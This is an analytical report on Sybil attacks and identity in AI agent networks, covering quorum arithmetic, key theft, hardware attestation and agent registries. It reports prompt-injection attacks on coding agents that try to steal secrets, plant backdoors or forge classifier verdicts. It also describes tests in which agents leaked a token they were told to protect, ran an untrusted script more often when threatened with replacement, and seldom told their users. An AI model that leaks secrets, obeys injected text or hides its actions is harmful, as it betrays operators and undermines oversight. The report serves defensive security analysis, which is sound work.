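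A larger q makes the attack harder, and setting q as a percentage of members makes it rise as the network grows. If newcomers needed signatures from more than 75% of members, agents 1 to 5 could not admit anyone on their own. But any five members could then keep out every newcomer, as they can already block key replacements under AIGA.

Choosing q does not determine what an honest voucher should check. An attestation that a newcomer does good work is not evidence that the newcomer is a separate party. Douceur's argument also applies to the three scanners that must approve a new agent in Pelto's protocol. Three corrupt scanners could approve any number of agents, and honest scanners would approve 61 agents belonging to one operator if all 61 produced good text.

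Douceur concludes that, without an authority, a large network could prevent Sybil attacks only under conditions that are "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable". Members would need to have nearly equal resources, test all newcomers simultaneously, and require more vouchers for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants. The argument is weaker for a network of 20 agents, whose operators may know one another and could arrange a simultaneous test. But if those operators decide from personal knowledge who may join, they are acting as the authority.

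An authority may also be less obvious than a certificate issuer. Douceur's examples include a platform that used keys built into devices and a storage system that derived each computer's identity partly from its internet address. The storage system therefore depended on the body that allocates addresses. Douceur warns that a change made for unrelated reasons can undermine such a system. For example, a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of the central allocation that the storage system relied on.

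### Is key theft necessary?

Aylward's claim that a Sybil attack on AIGA requires stealing a supermajority of its keys would not hold in an open network, where each new key has the same vote as an old one. In its threat model, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes running a swarm of individually valid identities from impersonating a registered agent with credentials the attacker does not control. Only impersonation involves someone else's key. An attacker in an open network might still steal a key for its good reputation, but when a vote counts each key once, creating a key is easier than stealing one.

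In a gated network, a newly created key is useless until somebody enrols it. *SkyChain Intelligence* (2026), a design for low-altitude AI systems such as drones, relies on this by using a blockchain that admits only authenticated members. According to the paper, this makes false identities much more difficult and costly to create. This claim is more careful than Aylward's, because an attacker who cannot use new keys still has several options besides theft.

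| Route | Where it works | What the attacker needs | Stolen member keys? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create new keys | Open networks | A computer | No | A gate, or a recurring cost for each identity |
| Have members vouch for false identities | Networks that admit newcomers on members' word | As many dishonest members as the rule requires vouchers | No | More vouchers, and independent checks on who controls the newcomer |
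| Enrol many agents | Gated networks | One operator with many agents, or several operators under common control | No | Limits per operator, and checks on who owns each operator |
| Corrupt the issuer | Gated networks | Control of the issuer or of its signing key | No | Several independent issuers, and a public log of certificates |
| Steal enrolled keys | Any network, but mainly useful in gated ones | A usable copy of each key | Yes | Keys that never leave a chip, and rapid revocation |
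| Hijack members | Any network | A way to influence what the agents sign | No | Restrictions on what an agent may read and sign |

In the last two routes, the attacker captures agents that belong to different operators. These agents are not false identities in Douceur's sense, but the effect on a vote is the same, since one party controls several votes that look independent. Reid and colleagues also count compromising other people's agents as a way to gain Sybil influence. Hijackers don't need to copy an agent's key, because they can get the agent to misuse it.

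Corrupting the issuer may also involve stealing a key, in this case the issuer's own. That one theft could replace sixteen thefts from members, because whoever holds the key can certify any number of new agents.

An attacker has to steal members' keys only if the issuer is honest and secure, never enrols the same party twice under different names, and admits only agents that nobody can manipulate. The second condition is the easiest to overlook. A certificate that binds a name to a hardware-protected key can show that two keys are on different chips, but one operator can buy both.

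Aylward's reference to a supermajority is also too optimistic, because five captured agents are enough to block a vote.

### How many identities an attacker needs

Suppose that 20 honest agents run an open network and an attacker adds s identities. The network now has 20 + s members, and its quorum rises as the attacker joins. The attacker can pass a proposal alone when

s > 0.75(20 + s)

This simplifies to s > 60, so the attacker needs 61 identities. They are 61 of 81 members, and 75% of 81 is 60.75.

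Blocking takes far fewer. The honest agents fail, even if all 20 vote yes, when

20 ≤ 0.75(20 + s)

This requires s to be at least 6.67, so seven identities are enough. With 27 members, a proposal needs 21 yes votes, but only 20 agents are honest. The seven only have to count as members, which under a rule like Pelto's means sending heartbeats, and they don't have to vote at all. In tests by Maleki and colleagues, a single laptop core kept about 80,000 identities active by signing heartbeats in a two-second window.

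In a gated network, the membership stays at 20 and the attacker has to capture existing agents.

| Attack on a vote that needs more than 75% of members | Identities needed to block | Identities needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Add identities to 20 honest agents | 7 | 61 |
| Capture some of the 20 agents | 5 | 16 |

The open network may be easier to attack, even though the attacker needs more keys there. Generating 61 new keys takes almost no effort, while capturing 16 agents may take 16 separate break-ins, unless the agents share a flaw that lets one malicious web page hijack them all.

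An attacker can also combine the two methods. Suppose it captures c of the original agents and adds s new identities. It can pass a proposal if s is greater than 60 − 4c, so each captured agent reduces the number of new identities it needs by four. With ten captured agents, it needs 21 new identities, for a total of 31 votes out of 41. It can block a proposal if 4c + 3s is at least 20, so two captured agents and four new identities are enough.

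Changing the threshold doesn't remove the problem. Under a simple majority rule, the attacker would need 20 added identities to block a proposal and 21 to pass one. Blocking would be harder than under the 75% rule, but passing would be much easier.

### The price of an enrolment

Making double enrolment expensive can be enough to protect a gated network, even if it remains possible. The usual method is to require something scarce for each identity, such as a phone number, an internet address or a certified device. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this often costs an attacker less than the designer expects, because one phone number or device can support several identities.

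Let K be the price of the shared resource, m the number of identities it can support, and c the other costs of each identity. If every identity needed its own resource, g identities would cost g(K + c). With sharing, they cost

K⌈g/m⌉ + gc

where ⌈g/m⌉ means g/m rounded up. Suppose an issuer requires a phone number that costs $1, each number can verify five agents, and the other costs are 10 cents per agent. An issuer that assumes one number per agent would expect 61 identities to cost $67.10. The attacker buys 13 numbers and pays $19.10.

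Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues find that estimates that assume one phone number per account overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They cite an earlier study of Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers that each supported five or more accounts. Limiting each number to one agent would stop attackers from saving money by reusing numbers, and would not raise the price for an honest operator with only one agent.

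Small changes to such limits can make attacks much cheaper. In 2023, the anonymity network Tor raised the number of relays (volunteer-run servers) it allows per internet address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that this cut the cost of controlling a quarter of Tor's hidden-service directories by 8% to 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

The cost of enrolling an identity is also spread over its lifetime. Maleki and colleagues point out in *Beyond Identity Creation* that an identity that costs K to create and lasts for T periods costs only K/T per period. An attacker that waits for an important vote may already have recovered the cost of its identities.

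For AIGA, the scarce resource would be approval of an operator's application, along with the risk assessment and tests it requires. These are harder to obtain than a phone number, but an operator that can reuse one risk assessment for seven similar agents avoids repeating much of the work. If the authority limits each operator to one agent, the attacker needs seven companies, and the defence depends on whether the authority can find out who owns them.

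### Why agents are cheaper to multiply than people

Douceur's paper opens with Judith Donath's remark that, some claim, people can have as many electronic personas as they have time and energy to create. Time and energy limit a person who runs twenty false accounts, because they have to write the posts and remember which account said what. Software agents can do this work themselves, so their owner can add another without giving it any attention.

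People also have bodies, which can be counted. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, contrast the biological features that human identity systems rely on with an agent's components, all of which its operator can change. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run many instances at once, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware. Copies with different names and instructions may behave differently enough to look unrelated, and honest agents from different operators may look alike because they run the same model.

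This weakens defences that would work fairly well for people. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for a knowledge base that agents maintain together, limits the influence of each new identity. But the total influence of m false identities still grows with m, and *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that an adversary can start thousands at a marginal cost near zero. With enough of them, the adversary can outweigh established members. The paper therefore calls for operator-level registration costs and limits on how fast new identities can appear.

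Waiting periods have a similar flaw, because a thousand agents can wait out the same month in parallel. *Deliberative Curation* considers a waiting period a weak barrier against a patient attacker. This is more convincing than the argument in *SkyChain Intelligence* that the time and expense of building a good reputation for many false members would make a large attack uneconomic. Reputation is a stronger defence if each agent must earn it through resource-intensive work that other parties check.

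Another approach is to require regular human work to keep each identity active. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, each with a short time limit and tied to one identity. If each person can solve at most τ tasks in a period, an attacker with m people can keep at most mτ identities active. With τ = 10, the 61 identities in the example would take seven people. The bound assumes that automated solvers almost always fail, which becomes harder to ensure as models improve. The scheme would also require the operator of every honest agent to provide a person in every period, which defeats much of the purpose of autonomous agents.

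### Counting the people behind the agents

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the number of agents was a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Reid and colleagues report that its roughly 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Users could register more than one agent and may have done so for fun, so this isn't evidence of 17,000 Sybil attacks. But if the site had held a vote with one ballot per agent, a typical reader would have greatly overestimated how many people supported the result.

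ERC-8004, the blockchain protocol for registering and rating agents, offers better evidence of manipulation. The network is open in the relevant sense, because anyone can create a wallet and use it to rate agents. An owner can get around the ban on rating their own agent by putting a little money into a new wallet and rating the agent from there, which requires no stolen key.

To find such wallets, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funds back through any intermediate wallets. If A first funded B, and B first funded C, they grouped B and C together. They also linked wallets across chains when the same address had first funded them. Any reviewer that shared a funding source with another counted as a suspected Sybil.

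By this test, suspected Sybils wrote 96.3% of scored ratings on BNB Smart Chain, 92.6% on Base and 41.4% on Ethereum. Only 76 wallets had submitted ratings on BNB Smart Chain, and 20 of them, all traceable to one funder, wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 ratings. Thousands of favourable ratings shown to a client there might therefore have come from one script.

The test can flag unrelated customers of one exchange, and it can also miss wallets that belong together. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, since many unrelated people may use the same one. With that exclusion, the test would not have linked 80 wallets on Base that one operator had funded through a contract. They found these wallets by tracing the funding transactions back to the operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.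 That pattern is much stronger evidence of common control than a shared funder alone.

The register of agents is harder to interpret than the ratings. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of registered agents, and a single transaction could register as many as 182. But some large owners are platforms that register agents for their customers. An account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Ownership looked much more even on BNB Smart Chain, where the top 1% of wallets owned 12.1% of agents. Yet one stock description of a trading agent appeared 49,187 times across the three chains, almost always on BNB Smart Chain. Thousands of customers may have used the same template, or a few parties may have spread their agents over thousands of wallets.

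Evidence supplied by reviewers did not help separate honest ratings from suspect ones. On Base, 770 ratings included purported proof that the reviewer had paid the agent. Suspected Sybils submitted 92.6% of them, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. On Ethereum, suspected Sybils submitted all 40 ratings that included a claim of payment or a completed task. The registry doesn't check these claims, so a reviewer can enter anything.

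Xiong and colleagues recommend verifying that the payment exists, went to the agent's registered wallet, and came before the rating. These checks would expose invented payments, but not an owner who uses a new wallet to pay and then rate its own agent, because that payment would be real. The owner would get the money back, less the fees.

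## How agents lose control of their keys

An attacker who can't enrol new identities in a gated network has to take over existing ones, for example by copying a member's signing key. How hard the key is to copy depends on where the agent keeps it and what else the agent does.

### Where the keys are

The simplest place to keep a signing key is a file on the agent's machine, often the configuration file that also holds its passwords for other services. The key can also be kept in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. Both let the agent restart and sign without anyone present, but other programs running under the same user account can usually read the key too. A cloud vault is a separate service that stores secrets and releases them only to programs that prove their identity. This keeps the key off the agent's disk, but the agent's program still has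 it in memory after fetching it. Some vaults never release the key and instead sign whatever message the agent submits.

Users can expose an agent's keys through careless setup. Penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly warns that if users of the AI assistant OpenClaw leave its administrative page open to the internet, outsiders can read its whole configuration file, including its signing keys (Krebs on Security, 2026).

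An AI agent is bad at protecting secrets even when its operator sets it up carefully. A conventional program that holds a key does only what its code specifies, but an agent chooses its actions based partly on text that strangers wrote, and it has tools that can read files and send messages. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined hidden text addressed to AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 43 texts it classed as attacks, 44% were attempts to steal the agent's secrets. One was disguised as an instruction update for an agent that labels bug reports, and told it to contact an outside server and print its environment variables. The percentage doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

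Agents may also reveal secrets to people who deceive or pressure them. Northeastern University describes researchers who posed as agents' owners and guilt-tripped the agents into providing documents they would otherwise have withheld. Signed instructions would help, but only if ordinary code checks the signature before the model reads the message.

### A forum that asked for a secret

At an internal hackathon in autumn 2026, AE Studio tested whether other agents could persuade a coding agent to reveal a secret. According to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the researchers gave agents built on nine models a private token, explicitly told them to keep it confidential, and asked them to repair a faulty pricing service. The agents could visit a forum where a swarm of 24 other agents offered help. To get help, an agent had to post its token and run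 an installation script.

| Forum | Agent posted the token | Agent ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm of 24 agents (181 trials) | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |

To tell how much of this gap is due to pressure from the swarm, we need to know whether the ordinary forum made the same demands. The threat of replacement clearly mattered. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that 34% of agents ran the script when the researchers said a different agent would replace them if they failed, compared with 19% without this threat.

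Running the script could be worse than posting the token, which would expose only one secret. A malicious script can copy every file the agent is allowed to read, including a signing key that nobody mentioned.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaks. The comparison is incomplete because content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a separate series of 49 runs, the researchers didn't mention the forum, but 80% of the agents opened it. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script.

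The agents seldom reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, 8 told their users unprompted and all 43 admitted it when questioned. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told their users unprompted and 109 admitted it when questioned. These totals must include runs outside the main test, since 15% of 181 is only about 27. An operator who wants to know whether a key has leaked should therefore ask the agent directly, and preferably also check the logs.

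These are press accounts of a hackathon, so the exact rates are less reliable than the basic finding that some current models will reveal a secret they have been told to protect. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, advises operators to assume that outsiders can obtain anything a model can access. For a signing key, this means keeping it in a separate program that accepts messages and returns signatures. The model then can't leak the key, although it can still submit an attacker's message for signing.

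### The Moltbook database

A service can also lose the credentials of all its agents at once. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, identified each agent by an API token, which the agent sends with every request, like a password. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found 1.5 million of these tokens in an exposed database in January 2026.

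The code for Moltbook's site, which every visitor's browser downloads, contained a key for the database. Publishing such a key is normal and safe if the database has rules about which rows each user may see. Moltbook had not set any, so anyone with the key could read and change everything. Using the agents' tokens stored in the database, an attacker could post and send messages as any agent, including the most popular ones. The database also held private conversations in which agents had shared OpenAI keys in plain text, so the leak also exposed accounts outside Moltbook.

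Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook secured the table of tokens 83 minutes later and closed the last gap at 01:00 the next day. Securing a database doesn't disable tokens already copied from it, and Wiz's timeline lists repairs to the database but no replacement of the tokens. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed, and its account doesn't identify anyone who used the tokens for an attack.

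Signing keys would have reduced the damage. To recognise an agent's token, a service must store either the token or something computed from it, and Moltbook stored the tokens themselves. To check signatures, it would have needed only public keys, which a thief can't use to impersonate an agent. But an attacker who could write to the database might still have replaced an agent's public key with their own, and the service would then have accepted the attacker's signatures and rejected the agent's.

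### Theft, cloning and misuse

An attacker who targets agent 7 in the 20-agent network may copy its key, copy the whole agent, or make the agent sign something without copying anything.

An attacker who copies agent 7's key can sign as agent 7 from any computer. Peers see valid messages, perhaps from an unfamiliar network address or in an unusual style. If agent 7 is still active, its messages may contradict the attacker's. The attacker can impersonate agent 7 until peers stop accepting the key, even if agent 7's machine is repaired or switched off. Switching it off helps the attacker, because agent 7 can no longer send messages that contradict the forged ones.

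Cloning copies the agent's memory, instructions and other credentials along with the key, for example by taking a snapshot of the virtual machine it runs on. Peers find the clone harder to recognise because it writes like agent 7 and remembers agent 7's past dealings with them. Replacing the signing key stops the clone from voting, but the operator must also replace every other credential in the snapshot. Cloning can also be innocent, as when an operator starts a second copy to share the work.

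When an attacker misuses an agent's key, the messages still come from the right machine, with the right key and the next sequence number, so peers see nothing unusual except perhaps the content. The misuse can continue for as long as the attacker can influence the agent, even if the operator replaces the key. That may be a single task, or much longer if the planted instruction gets into the agent's long-term memory. If the attacker gets agent 7 to sign an attestation for the attacker's own agent, that attestation remains valid even after the operator has cleaned agent 7's memory.

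Of the attacks on GitHub, 56% tried to misuse the agent's existing powers rather than obtain secrets, so protecting the key would not have stopped them. Some tried to make the agent do an extra task, such as following an account or adding a hidden backdoor. Others tried to forge its verdict, for instance with a fake note from a classifier saying that a submission had passed.

### Limiting how long a stolen key works

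**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. The operator keeps agent 7's long-term key well protected and uses it to sign a certificate for a working key that is valid for, say, one hour. Agent 7 signs its daily messages with the working key, and peers check both the certificate and its expiry time. If someone steals the working key at a random moment, it stays valid for another 30 minutes on average. The protection fails if the thief can also obtain new certificates, so the program that renews them must be out of the agent's reach. Credentials that depend on a parent's heartbeats apply the same idea to child agents.

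AIGA supplements an agent's long-term key with a short-lived credential called a liveness token. When the agent checks in, the authority examines evidence about its software and issues a token that names the agent's key, the installation it runs on and an expiry time. Medium-risk agents, such as trading bots, check in every five minutes. A thief who stole only the key would have no token for their own machine. Aylward requires peers to accept a token only from the installation it names, but doesn't explain how they can tell which installation sent a message. If peers can't tell, a thief who copies both the key and the token can use the token until it expires.

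**Rotation** replaces a key on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects theft. The agent generates a new pair of keys, proves that it holds the old private key, and asks the registry to list the new public key. Peers then reject anything signed with the old key. With rotation every 30 days, a copy stolen at a random moment works for 15 days on average, which is long enough to influence a vote. A thief who has the old private key can also give the same proof and ask the registry to list the thief's own public key instead.

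**Revocation** cancels a key early, but only once somebody knows that it is no longer safe. The operator reports the theft to the issuer, using some proof of identity other than the stolen key. The issuer adds the key to a signed list, and peers download the list and reject the key. The thief's time is therefore

T = t_detect + t_report + t_publish + t_fetch

where the terms are the times taken to notice the theft, report it, publish the new list and get it to the peers. AIGA's authority publishes its quarantine list every 15 minutes. If the operator takes three days to notice the theft, publishing every minute instead would hardly help. In an open network no issuer can cancel a key, so its owner has to persuade the peers directly.

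When a key is revoked, peers must also decide which older messages to accept. Votes that agent 7 signed before the theft should still count, but the thief can put last week's date on a vote signed today. Peers can tell the earlier votes from the backdated ones only if they or a public log recorded when each vote arrived.

**Detecting one key in two places** can shorten t_detect. Suppose agent 7's last heartbeat was number 4,812, and both agent 7 and a clone now send number 4,813. Peers accept whichever arrives first and reject the other as a replay. If they keep the rejected message and see that it differs from the accepted one, they know the key has signed two different messages with the same number. The cause may be a restored backup rather than theft, so peers should suspend the key and contact the operator.

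A thief can avoid this test by waiting until agent 7 is offline, or by signing attestations that carry no sequence number. If peers accept any number higher than the last, the thief can also send one heartbeat numbered 1,000,000 and make them reject all of agent 7's genuine heartbeats, which have lower numbers. Peers should therefore treat a sudden jump in the numbers as suspicious too.

AIGA's check-ins might expose some clones, although Aylward doesn't claim this. The agent and the authority change their session key with every message. If a clone copies the session and checks in first, the original's next check-in won't match what the authority expects. The authority can detect this mismatch but can't determine which of the two is genuine.

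### Rotation with the approval of peers

Aylward's scheme for the two highest risk tiers makes peers part of the rotation. Agent 12 would replace its key as follows:

1. A timer, set for example to 30 days, or an order from the authority starts the process.
2. Agent 12 generates a new key pair inside its TEE and broadcasts the public key to its peers.
3. Each peer verifies agent 12's current identity and signs the new public key.
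4. Once more than 75% of its peers have signed, which means 15 of the other 19, agent 12 sends their signatures to the authority.
5. The authority checks the signatures, lists the new key and revokes the old one.

Aylward says that key rotation "defeats permanent identity theft". That is true if the thief does nothing about the rotation. If someone copies an agent's key on day 12 and the agent replaces it on day 30, the copy becomes useless after 18 days.

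A thief who acts first may lock out the real agent 12 instead. Aylward doesn't specify how peers should verify the agent's current identity. If they ask for a signature with the current key, the thief can provide one. The thief sends peers a new public key shortly before day 30, collects 15 signatures and submits them. The authority then revokes the old key, leaving the thief as the registered member. Aylward provides an appeal against quarantine but not against a mistaken rotation.

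To make the request, the thief must still open a session with the authority, which requires a hardware report about the agent's protected kernel as well as a signature. A thief running the genuine kernel on similar hardware might be able to supply such a report. The authority could prevent this by accepting the request only from the installation it originally certified, but the only check Aylward lists at this step is the peers' approval.

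If agent 12 hears of the thief's request in time, it can object, and its peers will then have two rival keys, each backed by the same old key. Both keys could get 15 signatures only if at least 11 peers signed both, so a rule that peers may sign only one new key per rotation would prevent two approvals as long as fewer than 11 peers are dishonest. The rule wouldn't ensure that the right key is approved, because honest peers may sign whichever request reaches them first.

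A coalition makes the thief much stronger. If agents 1 to 5 support the thief, the thief needs only 10 of the 14 honest peers, and with 15 colluders among the peers, the thief needs no honest support. The five can also block agent 12's own replacement by withholding their signatures, which can keep a stolen key in use until the authority revokes it by some other means.

The scheme also covers the wrong agents if the aim is to limit ordinary theft. In the top two tiers, the key must stay inside protected hardware, so a thief has to defeat that hardware to copy it. If the weakness remains on day 30, the thief can copy the new key too. Aylward puts coding assistants in a low tier, where the key may sit in a file and peer-approved rotation doesn't apply. The agents AE Studio tested were of this kind.

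Committing to the next key in advance would deal with the race to replace a stolen key better than a peer vote. At enrolment, agent 12's operator generates two key pairs, registers the first public key and a hash of the second, and stores the second private key offline. At the first rotation, the authority accepts only a public key that matches the registered hash, and the operator must submit a hash of the following key with it. Someone who steals the current key can't produce a matching replacement, no matter how quickly they act or how many peers support them. The operator has to keep the next private key where the agent can't read it, and bring it out every 30 days.

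## What hardware-backed keys guarantee

A security chip is meant to hold the only copy of a signing key, whereas an operator who stores a key offline still has a copy that someone could steal. The chip generates the key itself, signs with it on request and has no command for reading it out, so neither the agent nor its operator ever sees it.

### How a chip creates, keeps and uses a key

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a separate chip in a computer or protected firmware in its processor. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that keeps keys away from the main operating system, as in Apple's phones and computers. Hardware security modules range from small tokens to data-centre machines that hold thousands of keys. These categories overlap. For example, the Internet-Draft *TPM Email Attestation* (2026) counts TPMs and smart cards as hardware security modules.

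Suppose agent 7's operator wants a signing key in a TPM. The chip already contains a secret random number called a seed. The operator's software sends the chip a template that specifies the key's algorithm and rules. The chip calculates a key pair from the seed and the template, and returns only the public key. The same seed and template always produce the same pair, so the chip can recalculate the key after a restart instead of storing it.

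The rules in the template protect the key. One forbids the chip from transferring it to another TPM. Another records that the chip generated the private key itself rather than importing it. A third limits the key to signing data that the chip has hashed, so the chip can refuse to sign forgeries of its own reports.

To vote, agent 7's program passes the vote to the chip, which hashes and signs it, then returns the signature. The private key never enters the computer's main memory. But the chip can't evaluate the vote, and it signs for any program that has permission to use the key.

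### How the chip proves where the key is

A signature looks the same whether the private key is in a chip or in a text file, so agent 7's peers need other evidence that its key is in hardware. Each TPM derives an endorsement key from its seed, and the chip's maker signs a certificate for the public half. The certificate shows that the holder of this endorsement key is a genuine TPM of that make. It doesn't cover agent 7's signing key, so the peers also need evidence linking that key to the endorsement key.

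Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes a registry of AI agents that relies on such proofs. The endorsement key can decrypt but not sign, so the May 2026 version of the draft uses an encrypted challenge:

1. Agent 7 sends a registrar, the company that enrols it, the maker's certificate and a public description of its signing key, including the rules.
2. The registrar checks that the certificate comes from a maker it accepts.
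3. It encrypts a random secret with the public endorsement key and attaches a hash of the signing key's description.
4. The chip decrypts the secret, but releases it only if it holds a signing key that matches the hash.
5. Agent 7 returns the secret, and the registrar concludes that both keys are in the same chip.

A signing key generated in software would fail attestation because the chip doesn't hold it, and an imported key's description would show that it was imported.

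The May version of this challenge could let one chip pass as two devices, which would help a Sybil attacker. Many TPMs have certified endorsement keys for more than one algorithm, and that version accepted either of two types and identified the device by a hash of whichever key the agent presented. Drake's version of 27 October 2026 accepts only one standard endorsement key per TPM. The registrar opens a session that only the holder of that key can take part in, then has the chip recreate the endorsement key and create the signing key. The chip's replies contain codes that only it can compute, which shows that both keys came from the same chip. Drake has tried this procedure on only four TPMs, and the draft's reference registrar still uses an older one.

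A security token can supply a manufacturer's certificate for the signing key itself, stating that the token generated the key and can't export it. Some enclaves give outsiders no proof that a key is held in hardware. On Apple platforms, Drake's registrar accepts the agent's claim that its key is in the enclave, and afterwards checks only that signatures come from the same key. A software key could pass the same check, so "hardware-backed" may be only a claim by whoever enrolled the agent.

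### What the signature shows

Suppose agent 7's key has passed the full TPM procedure, and its peers receive a vote with a valid signature. If the maker certified only genuine chips, the registrar did its checks and the chip has no exploitable flaw, then agent 7's chip computed that signature, and nobody can readily copy the key and sign elsewhere. Four other conclusions don't follow:

- **That the agent was uncompromised.** Drake accepts that malware on the agent's machine may be able to use the chip to sign as the agent. Showing which software the machine had loaded takes a separate report.
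- **That the statement is true.** The chip signs a false attestation as readily as an accurate one.
- **That two devices have two owners.** The maker's certificate identifies a chip, not the person who bought it.
- **That the maker is honest.** A dishonest maker could certify an endorsement key that it keeps in a file, and a program using that key could answer the challenge just as a chip would.

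The signature also doesn't show where the agent was running. *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026), a companion draft from March, said that a receiving server could verify that an email "was composed on a device containing a genuine hardware security component". A month later, Drake narrowed this to say that the sending system has access to such a component. The narrower claim is right, because an agent in a rented data centre can send each message to a chip in somebody's office for signing.

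Peers usually receive a short-lived token from the registrar instead of the maker's certificate. The token lists the kind of hardware the agent used, and peers rely on the registrar to have checked it.

### One device for each identity

Drake's draft is the fullest proposal for using such hardware against Sybil attacks on agent networks. Several registrars would compete to enrol agents, but they would all report to one registry. The registrar computes a fingerprint from a TPM's endorsement key or a security token's serial number and submits it to the registry. The registry records the fingerprint permanently and rejects any attempt to enrol the same device under a second identity, even after the first has been retired.

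The draft is another individual submission without formal standing at the IETF. Drake runs the first registrar, 1id.com, and both services the draft lists as accepting its identities. In May, Drake reported just over 20 enrolled test identities, so there is little evidence yet of how well the system would resist attackers.

The draft sorts identities into five tiers:

| Tier | Where the key is | Protection against copying | One device per identity? |
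|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM certified by its maker | Strong | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security token certified by its maker | Strong | Yes |
| Enclave | A secure enclave | Depends on whether the maker's evidence confirms it | No |
| Virtual | A virtual TPM or a cloud key service | Depends on the cloud operator | No |
| Declared | Software | None from hardware | No |

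The last two columns differ because protecting a key and limiting the number of keys are separate problems. A data-centre security module may protect its keys very well, but its owner can create a thousand of them. Drake therefore doesn't count a separate key or partition in such a module as a separate device.

### What 61 identities cost

The attacker who wanted to outvote 20 honest agents in an open network needed 61 identities. If the network admitted only sovereign and portable identities, the attacker would need 61 devices, and

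cost = identities × price

At an assumed price of $50 per device, the 61 devices needed to pass proposals would cost $3,050. Blocking every proposal takes seven identities, which would cost $350. Under the May version's rules, a chip with two accepted endorsement keys could have provided two identities, so 31 devices, costing $1,550, would have been enough to pass proposals.

The April and May versions of the draft say that needing a separate device for each identity makes large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible". That depends on the scale. A million identities would cost $50 million, which would ruin most spammers. The idea comes partly from email, and *TPM Email Attestation* points out that spam has depended on messages costing almost nothing to send. But if a vote among 20 agents decides on a payment of $100,000, an attacker can easily afford to spend $3,050. In October, Drake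 made the more modest claim that the system relies on identities being costly to obtain and accountable once used.

The real price may also be well below $50. A company with 61 office computers probably already has 61 TPMs, so using them costs it almost nothing. An attacker who controls other people's computers through malware may be able to enrol their chips, which would prevent the owners from enrolling them later. An attacker could also sell the devices after the vote. At $30 each, the net cost would fall to 61 × $20 = $1,220. The attacker would lose the identities, because whoever holds a device controls its key, but the vote would be over. An attacker who keeps the devices can use them in every later vote, which spreads the cost over more votes.

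Honest operators may pay more per identity than attackers do. If an agent's only device breaks, Drake provides no way to regain control of its identity, so a careful operator will enrol a second device as a backup, bringing the total to $100. An attacker doesn't need backups for identities that only have to last for one vote. The extra cost matters for operators with many agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that machine identities in companies, which include access tokens and service accounts as well as AI agents, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. Even if only one in 80 of these were an agent that needed its own identity, a company would have about one such agent per employee and pay $100 for each.

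### Virtual TPMs and device farms

A virtual TPM is software that behaves like a TPM for a virtual machine. It can keep a key from programs inside that machine, but the company that runs the physical server controls the virtual TPM and can create as many as it likes. A customer can also get more of them by renting more machines. At an assumed two cents per machine per hour, 61 virtual machines, each with a virtual TPM, would cost $1.22 for an hour. Drake therefore forbids registrars from placing evidence in the sovereign tier if they know it comes from a virtual TPM.

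An attacker could buy 61 genuine security tokens, plug them into one computer through USB hubs, and enrol each as a separate identity. A single program could then cast all 61 votes. The enrolments would break no rule, because the draft allows a dedicated token to support an additional identity. The attacker would have to pay for 61 devices, but the other members would still mistake one voter for 61. To find out who owns the tokens, the network would need evidence about the operators, which the registry is designed not to record.

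Corrupting a registrar could be cheaper than running a device farm. A registrar that invents fingerprints can label any number of software keys as physical TPMs. The registry's check would catch a duplicate fingerprint but not an invented one, and Drake acknowledges that the check doesn't limit the damage a dishonest registrar can do. A dishonest registrar could also record agent 12's real device against somebody else's key, permanently preventing agent 12 from enrolling it. Drake relies on audits and the threat of losing accreditation to deter registrars from cheating.

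### Exclusion and privacy

A network that accepts only the top two tiers excludes agents that have only a virtual TPM or a software key. Many of these agents run on rented cloud machines and may be honest. Their operators could buy security tokens and have them sign over the internet, but signing would be slower and somebody would have to look after the device.

Drake's draft admits agents without hardware to the declared tier and leaves each network to decide how much to trust them. The May version suggests a limit of 20 such enrolments per hour from one internet address, but an attacker with four addresses could still enrol 61 agents within an hour. An attacker can ignore the hardware tiers if the network gives these agents full votes, but giving them none excludes their honest operators. The network could instead let them do low-risk work and build a record of good conduct. Drake argues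 that years of good conduct by a software-only agent are better evidence of trustworthiness than a new chip.

A permanent identity also makes an agent easy to track. The registry keeps device fingerprints out of its public answers, but every service that deals with the agent can see the same identifier, so services can combine their records. The May version defends this by arguing that the usual reasons for letting people use pseudonyms, such as protecting political speech, don't apply to machines. This overlooks the people agents work for. If a personal agent books a medical appointment and later orders groceries, the identifier can connect the two and reveal something about its user. Drake's October version recognises that the identifier can expose information about operators and users, and suggests that applications could let an agent prove its tier without revealing which agent it is.

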